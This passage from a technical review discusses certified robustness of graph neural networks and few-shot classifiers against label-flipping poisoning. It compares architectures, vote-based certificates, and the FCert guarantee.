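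No architecture was best in every case. SGC, the linearised GCN, was usually at least as robust as the ordinary GCN, and far more robust on PolBlogs at small budgets. Skip connections helped most on Citeseer. Adding layers usually reduced robustness or made no difference. Using the graph helped against a few label flips, perhaps because averaging over neighbours makes nodes of the same class more alike, so that several labels support each prediction. On Cora-ML at a budget of 50%, however, more of the MLP's predictions held than the GNNs'.

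In many cases, robustness stopped falling at intermediate budgets. The GCN on PolBlogs kept 42% of its predictions whether the attacker could flip 15% or 30% of the labels, then collapsed at 50%. Sabanayagam and colleagues had not expected this and did not explain it. One possible explanation is that, with two classes, an attacker can do a lot of harm with the fewest flips by making the model put every node in the same class. If the model had put 58 of 100 test nodes in class A and 42 in class B, predicting B everywhere would change 58 predictions and keep 42. Changing those 42 as well would mean reversing the classes, which takes many more flips. This would explain the level of the plateau on PolBlogs and Cora-ML, but not the steadier decline on Citeseer.

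In one experiment on simulated graphs, Sabanayagam and colleagues compared 10 labels per class with 20 and found similar behaviour, with the same ranking of models and the same plateau. The attacker's budget was a fixed share of the labels, so doubling the labels also doubled the number of flips allowed. The result therefore agrees with the prediction that scarcity makes little difference under a proportional budget, and implies that a single flip does less harm when there are more labels. However, the experiment compared only two label counts and did not include real graphs.

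The total number of labels doesn't reliably indicate robustness across different tasks. On the full Citeseer graph, with six classes and 120 labels, allowing one flip reduced the GCN's certified accuracy from 66.0% to 10.7% and SGC's from 65.3% to 35.3%. APPNP did much better on two-class Cora-ML with one flip out of only 20 labels. Each node was certified separately, so one flip wouldn't do all this damage at once. The graphs, classes and regularisation also differ, but the comparison shows that 120 labels can leave most predictions vulnerable to a single well-chosen flip.

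### The difference between unproven and vulnerable

When an exact certificate fails, the solution contains the label flips that cause the failure. On the Karate Club network, which records friendships among 34 members of a sports club, a flip found this way cut a GCN's accuracy by 50%. A failed partition certificate does not identify harmful flips. Suppose five models vote for class 1 and four vote for class 2. The formula guarantees the prediction against zero flips, because one corrupted model could reverse the result. But a false label might not change that model's vote for this test node or any other.

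The certificate also applies only to the vote. With 80 groups, the vote's clean accuracy on Cora-ML fell to about 40% because each model had only ten labels. That drop does not show how easily an attacker could mislead a single GCN trained on all 843 labels.

It is hard to measure how far a vote's real robustness exceeds its guarantee. Gosch and colleagues planned an edge attack against an ordinary GCN and used the same changes against a vote of 800 models, but the vote's accuracy hardly changed. An attack designed for the vote might do better, but it would have to account for the groups and the training of every model, and they know of no established way to do this. They also cite Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026), who found that for images, guarantees from votes are too pessimistic with few groups and nearly exact with many. If the same holds on graphs, scarce labels lower the guarantee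 in two ways, because they force the defender to use few groups and because the certificate for a vote with few groups understates its robustness.

### Guarantees for meta-learners

FCert, a few-shot classifier for images and text, offers no guarantee against poisoning when each class has fewer than three support examples. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, proved that its guarantee is tight: if it covers $T$ poisoned examples, some attack with $T+1$ either changes the prediction or produces a tie. So the lack of a guarantee with one or two support examples per class reflects a real weakness of the classifier, whereas a failed vote does not necessarily reflect one.

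FCert can guarantee a prediction against more poisoned examples than splitting the support set into groups and taking a vote would. In a five-way, five-shot task, five groups would each contain five examples and would often lack some of the classes. Even a unanimous vote would guarantee the prediction against only two poisoned examples in total. FCert compares every query with all 25 examples and can tolerate two poisoned examples in each class, ten in total, if the classes are far enough apart. This works because the encoder is already trained and the attacker can't alter it, so a poisoned example changes only its own distance to the query.

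A graph meta-learner that classifies by distance could use the same rule against swapped support labels if its encoder were frozen and the graph had no false edges. The rule doesn't apply to learners like Meta-GNN, in which every support example changes weights shared by all classes.

The exact label certificates could also cover a support vector machine that a defender trains on the outputs of a frozen GNN encoder, because the integer program works with any kernel. A two-way, ten-shot task has 20 labels, the size that Sabanayagam and colleagues handled on Cora-ML. The certificates would not cover a prompt, because it changes the encoder's input, and therefore the kernel, during training. In a two-way, one-shot task there would be nothing to certify, since a single flip leaves both support nodes with the same label.
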